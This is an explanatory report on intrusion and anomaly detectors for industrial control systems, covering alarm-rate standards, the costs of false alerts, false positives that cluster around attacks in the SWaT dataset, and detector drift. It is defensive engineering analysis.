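Process plants have targets for the number of alarms one operator should receive, and most take them from two documents, ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191. ISA-18.2 is a standard that the International Society of Automation first issued in 2009 and, according to ISA, updated in 2016. EEMUA 191 is a guide from a British engineering users' association. Its fourth edition came out in December 2024, according to Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024). Plants' performance reports often copy their targets directly from these documents, according to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering.

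IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines the targets in one table:

| Measure, per operator console | Target | Sub-optimal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | About 1 | About 2 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | Up to 10 | Up to 20 | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Up to 2.5% | More than 2.5% |

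An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive within ten minutes. Process Engineering's *Alarms should not undermine safety and productivity* quotes EEMUA 191, which describes an average above 5 alarms per ten minutes as "likely over-demanding" and one above 10 as "very likely unacceptable".

The average of one alarm every ten minutes comes from an estimate of how long an alarm takes to handle. The IChemE Safety Centre expects an operator to need about ten minutes to assess the situation, correct it and see the reading start to recover. Hollifield, in *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates*, rounds the target to 150 alarms a day and calls about 300 the "maximum manageable". He works for an alarm-management vendor and sits on the ISA-18 committee. He notes that handling time depends heavily on the alarm. If a pump has stopped, the operator restarts it or starts the spare, but a high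 level in a tank with three inlets and three outlets could have many causes, and an operator might handle only a few such alarms in an hour.

The target rate of one alarm every ten minutes allows 144 a day. Three false alerts from a detector would use about 2% of that allowance and 29 would use 20%, but they would add to the alarms the plant already has, and Hollifield reports that some chemical plants generate thousands a day. The guidance also recommends giving only about 5% of alarms high priority, or around seven of the 144. If the plant treats every possible attack as high priority, three false alerts a day would use about 40% of the high-priority allowance.

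A possible attack probably also takes longer than ten minutes to check. The operator has to work out which readings caused the alert and whether the equipment is faulty, and someone may have to examine the controllers and the network. If each check takes two hours, an illustrative figure, 29 alerts a day would take 58 hours of work, more than seven people could do in eight-hour shifts, while three alerts a day would take about six hours.

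A plant can meet its daily alarm target and still have bursts too fast for an operator to handle. In Hollifield's example, a plant averages 138 alarms a day over a week, which is within the target, but 118 of the week's alarms arrive in one 40-minute period and 134 in another of 30 minutes. If an operator can deal with at most ten alarms in ten minutes, 182 of these 252 alarms are likely to go unhandled. A plant with many detectors could have the same problem when a start-up or a process upset disturbs them all at once.

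According to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from the UK safety regulator HSE, every alarm should be relevant to the operator and have a defined response. However few alerts there are, one that only reports unusual readings does not meet these conditions until the plant has decided who investigates it and what they may do.

### Recorded harm and the cost of stopping

Conventional alarms provide the clearest examples of the harm too many alerts can do. In September 1998, explosions at a gas plant at Longford in Australia killed two people, injured eight and cut off Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, reports that the plant's operators routinely ignored alarms, which arrived at a rate of 300 to 400 a day. Hollifield's maximum manageable rate is 300 a day, so operators were ignoring alarms at an average rate at most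 a third above that limit.

The Pryor Trust gas well in Oklahoma blew out in 2018 after the drillers on both shifts had switched off the entire alarm system. IOGP's *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024) estimates that the system would have produced numerous non-critical alarms in the 14 hours before the blowout, and that this is probably why the drillers switched it off. The crew had also skipped required checks for flow from the well, so the alarms were only part of the cause. Still, the case shows how alarms that at first only waste time can lead a crew to miss a warning.

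A false alert about an attack could also stop production. Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020), in *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS*, interviewed 19 people, including testbed researchers, security experts and engineers from steel and water plants. They concluded that a plant may shut down for hours when it identifies an attack. When it identifies an ordinary fault, it usually keeps running while the maintenance team investigates, or it switches to spare equipment. Eighteen of the 19 interviewees had no method for telling an attack from a fault.

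The worry is therefore that a detector will report a failed sensor as an attack and the plant will stop unnecessarily. One participant saw "no need to shut the whole system" when the cause might be a fault. The concern is reasonable, but it comes from interviews in an opinion paper. The production stoppage that Ahmed and colleagues cite, at the carmaker Renault, followed a real attack. They describe no plant shutdown caused by a false alert and do not estimate what one would cost.

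Figures for the other costs come largely from companies. Ndichu and colleagues rely partly on industry reports for the volume of alerts and the backlog of investigations in security operations centres, and they cite IBM's estimate that an average data breach cost $4.88 million in 2024. IBM sells security products, and a data breach differs from a flooded pumping station or a damaged turbine. An operator would do better to start from the plant's own repair costs and lost output.

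### A cost model

An operator can combine these costs in a simple model. A false alert always costs the time of the people who investigate it and the work they leave undone. Sometimes it also causes an unneeded shutdown. Write C for its average cost:

C = investigation + interrupted work + q × shutdown

where q is the share of false alerts that end in a shutdown. If the detector raises F false alerts a year, the plant suffers n attacks a year, and the detector catches a share d of them, the yearly cost is

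F × C + n(1 − d) × L

Here L is the loss that a timely response would avoid, minus the cost of the response. The second term is the expected loss from missed attacks.

All figures in this example are illustrative. An investigation costs $300, interrupted work $200 and a shutdown $50,000. The plant suffers one attack a year, and a timely response avoids a loss of $1 million. The detector makes a decision every 30 seconds, and its false positives come in runs of ten. Raising the threshold reduces both the false alerts and the share of attacks caught. The last three columns give the yearly cost for different responses.

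| False-positive rate | False alerts a year | Attacks caught | Investigate only | One false alert in 20 stops the plant | Every false alert stops the plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,051 | 95% | $576,000 | $3.2 million | $53.1 million |
| 0.1% | 105 | 90% | $153,000 | $415,000 | $5.4 million |
| 0.01% | 10.5 | 70% | $305,000 | $332,000 | $831,000 |
| 0.001% | 1.05 | 50% | $501,000 | $503,000 | $553,000 |

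The cheapest setting drops from 0.1% to 0.01% if one false alert in 20 stops the plant. If every false alert stops the plant, the cheapest setting is 0.001%, even though the detector then misses half the attacks. In that case, a 0.1% setting would cost the plant $5.4 million a year to avoid most of a $1 million loss, so the plant would be better off without the detector.

The result also depends on how often attacks occur. If this plant suffered one attack every 20 years, having no detector would cost an average of $50,000 a year. Running the detector at 0.1% would cost about $58,000 a year, even if nobody stopped the plant. At 0.01%, the cost would fall to about $20,000. Few operators know whether to expect an attack every year or every 20 years, so they should calculate the costs for both before choosing a threshold.

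### When to raise an alert

The same costs give a rule for a single alert. Let p be the probability that it is real. Responding avoids a loss of L if it is real and wastes C if it is false, so the system should raise the alert when the expected benefit exceeds the expected waste:

pL > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (C + L)

With the illustrative figures, an investigation costs $500 and could avoid a loss of $1 million, so it is worthwhile if the alert has more than about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being real. An alert with a 1 in 118 chance is well worth investigating, even though it is almost certainly false. If the response includes stopping the plant, the cost C rises to $50,500 and the probability p that the alert is real has to exceed 4.8%, or about 1 in 21, so the same alert does not justify that response.

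Low precision is therefore not enough to condemn a detector. In *Stanton et al., in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff**

Kragt and Bonten (1983) found that only 7% of conventional alarms led to operator action. Responding to an alert is worthwhile if its cost is low enough given the chance that the alert is real.

The rule applies to the least convincing alert that a threshold lets through, which is less likely to be real than the average one. In the table, raising the rate from 0.1% to 1% adds 946 false alerts a year and catches one more attack every 20 years. Only about one in 18,900 of the extra alerts is real, so they are not worth investigating, even at $500 each.

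Designers can also express the rule in terms of the anomaly score. Let ℓ(s) be how many times more common a score s is during attacks than in normal operation. By Bayes' rule, the condition becomes

ℓ(s) > (1 − π) / π × C / L

If one decision in 1,051,200 falls within an attack and someone handles every flag separately, a score has to be about 530 times more common during attacks than during normal operation to justify an investigation, and about 53,000 times more common to justify stopping the plant. Few test records contain enough attacks and normal operation to establish a ratio that high.

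So it usually makes sense to investigate first and stop the plant only if the investigation finds further evidence. To raise the chance that an alert is a real attack from 1 in 118 to the 1 in 21 needed for a shutdown, the investigation has to find something about six times as common in attacks as in false alerts. An unexplained change to a controller's program might be enough. For office computing, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a similar middle course between acting on every signal, which is costly, and ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless.

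An attack can do damage while operators investigate an alert, which leaves less for a later response to prevent. Ahmed and colleagues note that a large tank can take a long time to overflow, while a sudden surge in an electric grid can damage equipment instantly. An operator at a waterworks may have time to send someone to check the tank's level. At a substation, automatic protection has to limit the damage, and the alert mainly helps people find out what happened.

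## Why false alerts gather around real attacks

In tests on industrial control systems, many false alerts come while an attack is under way in another part of the plant, or in the minutes and hours after one has ended. Some reflect a real disturbance that the attack left behind. Others come from how the detector computes its score or how researchers label the data.

### The process is still recovering

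After an attacker stops interfering, tanks still have to drain or refill, and pressures and chemical levels have to settle. Readings from this recovery period are labeled "normal" although the process is still disturbed.

Suppose the autoencoder's two sensors measure the water levels in two connected tanks, and an attacker has pumped extra water into the second one. The attack ends at 12:00, and the second tank drains back to its usual level over the next 15 minutes.

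| Time | Label | Reading | Score | Flagged (threshold 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:59 | Attack | (1.0, 2.0) | 0.5 | Yes |
| 12:05 | Normal | (1.0, 1.6) | 0.18 | Yes |
| 12:10 | Normal | (1.0, 1.3) | 0.045 | Yes |
| 12:15 | Normal | (1.0, 1.1) | 0.005 | No |

At 12:10 the score is still more than twice the threshold. The detector is correctly flagging a mismatch between the tanks, but every reading it flags after 12:00 counts as a false positive.

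In *Cyberattack Detection using Deep Generative Models with Variational Inference*, Chandy, Rasekh and colleagues (2018) looked for this effect in a simulation. They trained a variational autoencoder on a year of normal operation in C-Town, the water network behind BATADAL, and then simulated three attacks of three or four days each. The attacks changed the tank levels at which pumps switch on or off. Each time an attack ended, the model signalled a second anomaly. To find out whether the network was still disturbed, they ran the simulation twice with the same random numbers, once with an attack and once without. The attacked network took some time to return to normal after the attack. This evidence is unusually direct, because nobody can repeat a day at a real plant without the attack.

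Recovery can last much longer than the attack. Goh and colleagues described a 12-minute attack on SWaT after which the water level took nearly two hours to settle, and the labels were misleading for that whole time.

### The disturbance spreads to other stages

SWaT's six stages pass water to one another, so a closed valve in one stage changes the flows and levels in others. A detector that monitors a single stage may flag this change. If researchers compare its alerts only with the attacks on that stage, they will count the alert as a false positive.

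*Security in Process* (Lohfink, Duque Anton and colleagues, 2019) traces one such disturbance through SWaT. Three short attacks came in quick succession. The first two falsified readings from a conductivity sensor in the fifth stage and had little effect. In the third attack, the attacker kept the inlet valve of the first tank open and held the tank's reported level constant, so the tank overflowed. The effects spread through the plant to the third stage, where a pressure reading that normally rises and falls in a regular cycle stayed low for unusually long, and the detector flagged it.

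Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, tested a model that learns how SWaT's sensors and actuators influence one another. For each alert, it also names the three channels with the largest errors. Their results for attack 33 on SWaT's list show the disturbance appearing elsewhere before it appears at its source:

- 14:21:12: The attacker sets the reported level of the first tank too high.
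- 14:23:00: The detector raises an alert and names a flow meter and a pump in the sixth stage and a valve in the third.
- 14:28:35: The attack ends.
- 14:29:40: The detector raises a second alert, which names the falsified level sensor.

The first alert is correct for the plant as a whole but would count as false for a detector responsible only for the sixth stage. The second alert identifies the right sensor but comes 65 seconds too late to match the label.

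### The window still contains the attack

A detector that scores windows of readings keeps using attacked readings after the attack ends. Suppose it takes one reading per second and averages the scores of the last 100, the same window length that Kim and colleagues used. Suppose also that each attacked reading scores 0.5, each normal one scores 0.005, and the process recovers as soon as the attack ends.

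| Seconds after the last attacked reading | Attacked readings in the window | Average score | Flagged (threshold 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 0.352 | Yes |
| 60 | 40 | 0.203 | Yes |
| 96 | 4 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 97 | 3 | 0.0199 | No |

The detector produces 96 false positives after the process has returned to normal. The delay is far longer with hourly data. Chandy and colleagues used windows of 24 hourly readings, so up to 23 windows after each attack still contained readings from it. The second anomaly they saw therefore probably reflects both physical recovery and leftover readings, and their paired simulations do not separate the two.

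Detectors that accumulate evidence have a similar memory. *A Model-Based Approach to Anomaly Detection* (Gonçalves, Menasché and colleagues, 2020) describes one for virtualised servers. The detector adds a token to a "bucket" whenever throughput is below a reference value, removes one otherwise, and raises an alert once all its buckets have overflowed. If an attack ends when the buckets are almost full, a few ordinary slow readings can trigger a false alert. GeCo's running total works similarly, which is why its designers capped it.

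### Scores based on change react twice

Some detectors compare recent errors with each other instead of with a fixed threshold. Kim and colleagues added up the prediction errors in a sliding window and flagged an attack if the 90th percentile of a series of these sums was more than six times the 20th percentile.

Suppose the sum is 1 in normal operation and 10 during an attack:

| Moment | Low value | High value | Ratio | Flagged |
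|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Soon after it starts | 1 | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Well into the attack | 10 | 10 | 1 | No |
| Soon after it ends | 1 | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Later | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

With this method, a constant error, such as one from a sensor whose normal level has shifted, does not keep the alert on. But each attack can produce two alerts, the second after the label has changed back to "normal".

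Sometimes a detector raises an alert only after the attack ends. In attack 41, the attacker lowered the reported level of a tank by 0.5 mm a second for 28 minutes, a total of about 840 mm. The error grew too slowly to stand out, but when the attacker stopped, the reading returned to the true level. Kim and colleagues' detector gave a low score at the start of this attack and a high one at the end. Koistinen and colleagues' detector, which responds only to sudden increases in its anomaly score, raised alerts 14 and 64 seconds after the end. Both alerts identified the falsified sensor.

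The same thing happened with attacks 19 and 32. The only alerts for attack 19 came 19 seconds after its label had ended, and the only alerts for attack 32 came 80 seconds after. Again, the alerts were for the right sensor. A strict count would treat these three attacks as missed and their alerts as false.

### The labels record what the attacker did

Researchers who stage an attack usually label the period when they interfered with the plant. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of the public data, points out that this period may not coincide with the damage to the physical process.

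In SWaT's attack 19, the intended effect was due well after the attack ended. The attacker falsified a conductivity reading from 18:10:43 to 18:15:01 so that the plant's reverse-osmosis unit would begin to shut down after 30 minutes, at about 18:41. According to Lohfink and colleagues, the shutdown did not occur. If it had, an alert about it would have counted as false, because the readings would have been labelled "normal" for almost 26 minutes by then.

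A label can also start too early. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (Dahm, Theos and colleagues, 2025) used signals from a research reactor at Purdue University. The researchers took recordings of normal operation and, after 120 seconds, inserted 70 seconds of false data that made the reactor appear to shut down. Most of the detector's errors occurred in the first part of the false data, which looked much like normal operation.

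Dahm and colleagues call these errors false positives, but precision was 1, which means the detector flagged no normal readings in these tests. Recall was about 0.81, so it missed about 19% of the false readings. The study is therefore evidence of missed readings at the start of an attack. It provides little evidence about false alerts afterwards, because the test sequences apparently stop when the false data do and the reactor itself was never disturbed.

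Small timing differences can also produce false alerts. Koistinen and colleagues' detector raised an alert 15 seconds before the label of attack 6 began, and it named the sensor that the attacker falsified. They had averaged the data into ten-second readings, which may account for most of that gap.

Labels can also be incomplete. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) describes an event where teams tried to attack SWaT. The organisers recorded only the successful attacks, so nobody can say whether the remaining alerts were false or were responses to failed attempts. Teams that keep trying until something works will produce many of these unexplained alerts close to the recorded attacks.

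### A worked case from 2019

Kim and colleagues published the most detailed breakdown of false positives on SWaT. Their models are several years old, but few later studies list each false positive with its time and probable cause. Their 20 merged false positives each lasted between 40 seconds and 4 minutes.

| Explanation by Kim and colleagues | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
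| Attack on another stage | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Long recovery | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Unrelated to an attack | 2 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

The models for stages 3 and 5 had no false positives. The counting rule partly explains the small number of recovery cases. Kim and colleagues counted an alert up to 15 minutes after an attack as a detection, because they expected the attack's effects to last. The table could therefore include only recoveries that took longer than 15 minutes.

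Many episodes are pairs from the start and end of the same event. Merging the pairs leaves 13 events, but the paper is inconsistent about how many are unrelated to attacks. Its summary table gives five unrelated events in stage 2, while its detailed list and part of the text give four, with the fifth traced to an attack on another stage. The detailed list is probably correct, which makes eight of the 13 events related to attacks and five unrelated.

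Some of the links to attacks also look wrong when compared with the attack times that Koistinen and colleagues list:

- One episode in stage 1 ended 98 seconds before the start of attack 17, its supposed cause. The attack can hardly have caused it, unless the recorded time marks the beginning of a longer window.
- Kim and colleagues link two episodes in stage 2 to attack 16, which had ended 11 hours earlier. Attack 22 is a better candidate, as it ended nine minutes before the first of them.
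- They link another episode in stage 1 to attack 38, but it began during attack 39.

The last two corrections change which attack an episode is linked to, but not the type of cause. The first correction leaves nine episodes, rather than ten, with a plausible link to an attack on another stage. Four of the nine began while the other stage was under attack, so they are false only if each stage is judged separately. The other five began between 4 and 24 minutes after the attack had ended, which suggests the disturbance had spread and the plant had not yet recovered.

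### Is the clustering more than chance?

SWaT's attacks are so close together that even random alerts would often fall near one. *SRLR* (2025), a study of another detector, counts 449,919 readings in the attack record, or about 125 hours. Attacks were under way for 12% of that time, which leaves about 110 hours of normal time. The 15 minutes after each of the 36 attacks cover at most 9 hours, or 8% of the normal time, and the hour after each covers at most a third.

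The real shares are smaller because many attacks begin before the previous hour is over. With the listed attack times, the first 15 minutes cover about 6% of the normal time and the first hour about 19%. These shares give a rough test for the 16 of Kim and colleagues' episodes that began when no attack was under way:

| Start of the episode | Share of normal time | Expected by chance | Observed |
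|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 minutes after an attack | 6% | 1 | 3 |
| 15 to 60 minutes after | 13% | 2 | 6 |
| Any other time | 81% | 13 | 7 |

Nine episodes began within an hour of an attack, compared with about three expected by chance. The episodes in a pair are not independent, so counting events is fairer. Six of the 11 events began within an hour of an attack, compared with two expected by chance. Random timing would produce six or more about 1% of the time.

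However, Kim and colleagues consider one of those six events unrelated, because they attribute it to a pump that never moved in training. Without it, five events remain, and chance would produce that many about one time in 20. The result supports clustering, but it comes from one detector and one dataset, and the one-hour limit is arbitrary. The 15-minute rule probably understates the effect, because it excluded some of the closest alerts.

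Koistinen and colleagues report that their false positives fell by 40% when they left out those close to attacks, but they do not define "close". If they left out alerts within an hour after each attack, randomly timed alerts would have fallen by about 19%, so 40% would still be well above chance. However, they also judged whether the alerts were related to the attacks, which is hard to do without knowing the answer in advance.

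Research on attacks against ordinary computers gives a reason for caution. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) studied detectors that represent a computer's processes, files and network connections as a graph. It measured closeness to an attack in graph steps rather than time. One detector's false positives were often close to an attack, but so were harmless items of the same type with a similar number of connections.

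A proper test on a plant would need the same kind of control group. Researchers could compare the hour after each attack with hours from other days when the plant was doing the same thing, such as refilling a tank or washing a filter. They would have to fix the distance limit beforehand and include late alerts that other studies count as detections. They could also shift the whole series of alerts by a random amount of time, count how many now fall near attacks, and repeat this many times. This keeps runs and pairs of alerts together, so that the clustering among alerts doesn't make the evidence look stronger than it is.

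The test should also check which equipment the alerts concern. Koistinen and colleagues concluded that their model for basic network traffic had detected nine attacks by chance, because its alerts consistently pointed to the wrong controllers.

### False alerts with no attack nearby

Kim and colleagues trace most of the unrelated episodes in stage 2 to equipment that behaved differently from the training data. The chemical pump P-201 never changed state during training, so their model apparently flagged any change as an attack. When the pump ran, it altered the salt level in the water, which led to another false positive from the sensor measuring that level.

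Chandy and colleagues found a similar case. One backup pump had run for only 16 of the 8,760 hours in their training data. In the test data it ran once, for three hours, and the model flagged a whole day with high confidence. The alert was that long because of the model's 24-hour window, but a harmless and probably planned operation triggered it. The pump happened to run before an attack, so a simple measure of the time between them could have linked the two.

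Other false positives have no visible cause. Lohfink and colleagues' detector flagged one period in the SWaT data in which they found no change in the values or rhythm of the readings.

Clustering around attacks also cannot explain why some detectors flag most normal readings. Shi and colleagues found that two models, GDN and NSIBF, flagged about 80% of SWaT's normal readings with thresholds set from training data. The hour after each attack covers only about 19% of normal time, so most of those false positives must have occurred at other times. Lasting changes in normal operation are a more likely cause.

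### What this means for operators

An alert during the recovery period is false according to the labels, but an operator may still want it, for example if a tank is still overflowing after the attacker has disconnected. Chandy and colleagues suggest that such alerts can show how long a plant remains under the influence of an attack, and they consider it reasonable to count this time as part of the attack. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate industrial detectors, also argues for treating an alert that continues until the plant has recovered differently from one in the middle of normal operation. Evaluators have to decide in their scoring rules how much credit to give a late alert.

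Such alerts may also take less work to handle than isolated ones. If someone is already investigating an attack, another alert from the same disturbance adds a few minutes of work, whereas an isolated alert starts a new investigation. This applies only if the operator knows about the attack. In attacks 19, 32 and 41, the late alert was the first sign from Koistinen and colleagues' detector, and an operator who dismissed it would have missed the attack altogether.

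The main danger is that operators come to expect alerts after an attack and overlook a second attack. On the last day of the SWaT record, attacks 37 to 40 all began within 35 minutes, with gaps of no more than eight minutes between them. An operator who attributed every alert in the 15 minutes after an attack to recovery would have ignored the start of three attacks. More than a third of all SWaT attacks began within 15 minutes of the end of another. Real intruders may not follow such a schedule, but one who knew that a plant silences alerts after an attack could use a minor attack to hide a serious one.

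Alerts from a spreading disturbance can also send people to the wrong place. In attack 33, the attacker was falsifying a sensor in stage one, but the first alert pointed to stages three and six. A technician who inspected the pump in stage six might have found it working correctly and closed the case.

Finally, a false-positive rate measured among attacks does not predict the rate in quiet operation. A simple model separates the two. If a detector raises u unrelated false alerts a day, the plant suffers a attacks a day, and each attack adds an average of m further false alerts, the daily total is

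u + a × m

Kim and colleagues' results on SWaT include eight false-alert episodes unrelated to any attack in 5.2 days, so u is about 1.5 a day. The other 12 episodes work out to one for every three attacks. With about 6.9 attacks a day, the total is 1.5 + 6.9 × 0.33, or about 3.8 false-alert episodes a day. At a plant attacked once a year, the second term is almost zero and the total falls to about 1.5 a day.

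That lower figure could still be too low or too high. Five days of data include few start-ups, repairs or changes of season, any of which could add false alerts. Some of the "unrelated" episodes may instead have been late effects of the attacks. Two of them began less than an hour after the three attacks that Lohfink and colleagues traced through the plant. An operator therefore needs a separate count from a long period without attacks. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* reports such a count for a detector based on physical rules, which raised no false alerts during SWaT's normal operation after the 2017 event.

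## What happens when normal operation changes

A detector compares a plant with a record of its past operation, but the plant keeps changing after the record ends, which researchers call drift. *DAICS* (Abdelaty, Doriguzzi-Corin and Siracusa, 2021) attributes drift to changes in the workflow, worn devices and communication links, new or removed equipment, and updates to firmware or settings. Adding a tank to a waterworks, for example, alters the readings of the sensors attached to it. For cameras that inspect factory products, *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) adds seasonal changes in lighting, worn tools and new batches of material. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued with agencies from six other countries, lists drift in process models as a significant risk of using AI in OT.

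Some normal behaviour is too rare to appear in the training data. Raman, Ahmed and Mathur's *Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2021) mentions ultrafiltration membranes that need cleaning every 30 minutes. A week of data would contain about 336 cleanings, but perhaps no pump replacement or cold start. A detector trained only on the most common way of running a plant flags the rarer ones, so Blakely trained on the full history of the sodium loop. Even in that history, 96.4% of the segments were steady operation, and none was a start-up or a shutdown.

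The public datasets also contain drift. Readings from AIT-402, a water-quality sensor in SWaT, ranged from 153 to 236 millivolts in the training data and from 141 to 328 in the test data. A flow meter in WADI never exceeded 2.3 cubic metres an hour in the training data but reached 3.3 in the test data. Abdelaty and colleagues saw these changes only during normal operation and assumed that no attack caused them, but the datasets' documentation does not explain them. Raman and colleagues found that a SWaT level sensor's readings were distributed differently in 2015 and 2020.

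Simulated data can understate how much normal operation changes. Kravchik and Shabtai found that many channels in SWaT, which was recorded on a physical testbed, differed greatly between training and test data, while all but one of the channels in the simulated BATADAL dataset barely changed. But the testbed recordings are too short to show a year's wear or a change of season. Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems*, note that ageing components become apparent only in real deployments.

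### How a 1% threshold stops meaning 1%

The two-sensor autoencoder shows how a small drift can make a threshold unreliable. Its threshold of 0.02 corresponds to a gap of 0.2 between the sensors. If the normal gap follows a bell curve around zero, 1% of normal readings exceed that limit. When one sensor gradually loses calibration and reads too high, the curve keeps its shape but moves towards the threshold.

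| Calibration error | Normal readings flagged | False positives a day, at one decision every 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 29 |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 79 |
| 0.1 | 9.9% | 285 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 1,440 |

An error of 0.1 is no larger than the ordinary mismatch in the original example, but it produces ten times as many false positives. Extra noise also increases false positives. If the sensors still agree on average but the spread of the gap between them doubles, the detector flags about 20% of normal readings.

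Drift can also hide an attack. If the sensor reads 0.1 too high and an attacker lowers its reading by 0.25, the typical gap is only 0.15, which is below the threshold.

### Five detectors on three datasets

Shi and colleagues measured the effect of drift on SWaT, WADI and HAI, using saved residuals from five detectors. These were GDN; GeCo; FuSAGNet, a graph model that both reconstructs and forecasts; TranAD, a transformer network that reconstructs readings; and NSIBF, which combines a neural model of the plant with a statistical filter. For each detector, they fitted a normal reference, consisting of the mean and covariance of its residuals in the normal training data. They scored each reading with the Mahalanobis-based measure e described earlier, which they call energy, and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training energies.

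On the SWaT test data, this threshold flagged 78.3% of normal readings for TranAD, 79.2% for FuSAGNet, 79.6% for GDN and 80.3% for NSIBF, but only 1.3% for GeCo. The four neural detectors also flagged 93% to 95% of attack readings, but that is of little use with so many false positives. GDN flagged attack readings only 1.17 times as often as normal ones, so a flag gave an operator almost no information. GeCo flagged 69% of attack readings, about 53 times its rate for normal ones.

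Setting the threshold on training data instead of held-out data may explain part of the excess, but it is unlikely to be the main reason, because the same procedure gave typical energies close to or below the expected level for all five detectors on HAI.

Shi and colleagues did not identify what changed physically at SWaT. GeCo may have performed better because its equations describe relations that still hold when production changes. For example, a tank's level depends on its inflow and outflow whether the plant runs fast or slowly. On WADI, however, GeCo's energies stayed low but its AUC was only 0.675, so a stable reference does not guarantee good detection.

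Even without obvious drift, a percentile threshold can flag more normal readings than intended. In a separate test of GDN on HAI, a threshold meant to flag 0.5% of normal readings flagged 2.19%. A scoring rule modelled on GDN's own kept the rate at 0.51%, but reduced the share of attack readings caught from 72% to 38%.

### When an update helps

The obvious remedy is to refit the reference to recent data. To decide when this is worth trying, Shi and colleagues devised a screen that needs no attack labels. It divides the recording into one-hour blocks and calculates

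D = median over all blocks of (median energy in the block ÷ p/2)

where p is the number of residuals. If the reference still fits, the average energy is p/2, so D should be roughly 1 or less. With 50 residuals, p/2 is 25, and a median energy of 1,000 in a typical hour would make D equal to 40. Because the screen uses medians, a short attack hardly affects it. An attack that lasted for most of the recording could raise it as much as drift would.

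Shi and colleagues recommend keeping the reference if D is below 3 and investigating an update if it is above 10. They make no recommendation in between. They chose these limits from GDN's three results and then applied them to the other detectors. Any limits between 1.94 and 62.5 would have given the same results, because none of the 15 combinations of detector and dataset had a D in that range. Seven combinations met the criterion for investigating an update: the four neural detectors on SWaT, and GDN, FuSAGNet and TranAD on WADI.

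They then compared three policies by AUC:

| Policy | Mean AUC, all 15 combinations | Mean AUC, the 12 without GDN |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.751 | 0.759 |
| Always update | 0.759 | 0.747 |
| Update only where the screen advises it | 0.809 | 0.805 |

Updating every combination achieved little because the losses nearly cancelled the gains. All eight combinations that the screen would have excluded got worse. GeCo's score on SWaT fell from 0.887 to 0.518, close to chance.

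There is less evidence for the selective policy's advantage than the number of combinations, 15, suggests. About 97% of the gain over never updating comes from three detectors on WADI, whose AUC rose by 0.204 to 0.335. GDN's normal energy on WADI rises in a single step, so all three may have benefited from correcting the same change in one two-day recording. On SWaT, only FuSAGNet improved.

The screen also used the whole recording to decide whether to update during that recording, whereas a working version would have only the data from past hours. It transferred poorly to a plant that distils chemicals in short batches. Of the 17 recordings there for which it advised an update, updating improved the results on five, worsened them on eight and barely changed them on four.

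### How an update can absorb an attack

A detector that uses an outdated reference for normal behaviour produces many false alerts, but updating the reference can lead the detector to treat an attack as normal. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) uses the term "drift-anomaly ambiguity" for the difficulty of telling a change in normal behaviour from an anomaly while the change is under way.

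When a detector's reference for normal operation is refitted to recent data, it can include data from an attack. Shi and colleagues refitted the reference every hour to a 12-hour window that ended an hour earlier. SWaT's longest attack lasts about ten hours, so by its end, eight or nine of the 12 hours in the window came from the attack.

A threshold based on the same window can fail much sooner. One per cent of 12 hours is about seven minutes, so once the window contains more than seven minutes of high attack scores, its 99th percentile is an attack score, and the detector flags only readings that score even higher. With hourly updates and a one-hour lag, this can happen within about two hours of the start of an attack.

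Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by skipping the next refit if more than 20% of the previous hour's readings exceeded a high recent threshold. The system could skip at most 24 refits in a row, so data from an attack lasting longer than a day could still enter the reference. Skipping a refit froze only the reference, and the alert threshold kept changing.

The table gives recall followed by the false-positive rate on SWaT:

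| Detector | Original reference and threshold | Original reference, 12-hour threshold | Guarded reference, 12-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 93.3% / 79.6% | 16.4% / 10.4% | 35.1% / 1.3% |
| FuSAGNet | 94.6% / 79.2% | 19.5% / 2.0% | 71.2% / 1.4% |
| TranAD | 93.4% / 78.3% | 1.0% / 2.2% | 7.1% / 2.1% |
| NSIBF | 94.1% / 80.3% | 71.1% / 3.3% | 40.2% / 4.7% |
| GeCo | 68.8% / 1.3% | 16.2% / 0.7% | 5.2% / 1.2% |

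Changing the threshold gave the four neural detectors fewer false positives, but most of them also lost most of their ability to detect attacks. With the 12-hour threshold, TranAD flagged attack readings less often than normal ones. NSIBF needed only a new threshold, while FuSAGNet performed far better with a new reference as well. GeCo needed neither change, and both made its performance much worse.

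The long attack strongly affects these figures because it accounts for about 70% of the attack readings that Shi and colleagues scored. Unguarded hourly updates lowered the AUC of all four neural detectors on SWaT when the scoring included this attack, but raised it by 0.125 to 0.328 when the scoring left it out.

A week-long window would dilute such an attack, since ten hours is only 6% of a week. But after a set-point change, the new readings would take days to make up most of the window. Process data alone may not distinguish a ten-hour attack from a ten-hour change in production. Operators need outside information, such as a maintenance log that records who changed the set-point and why.

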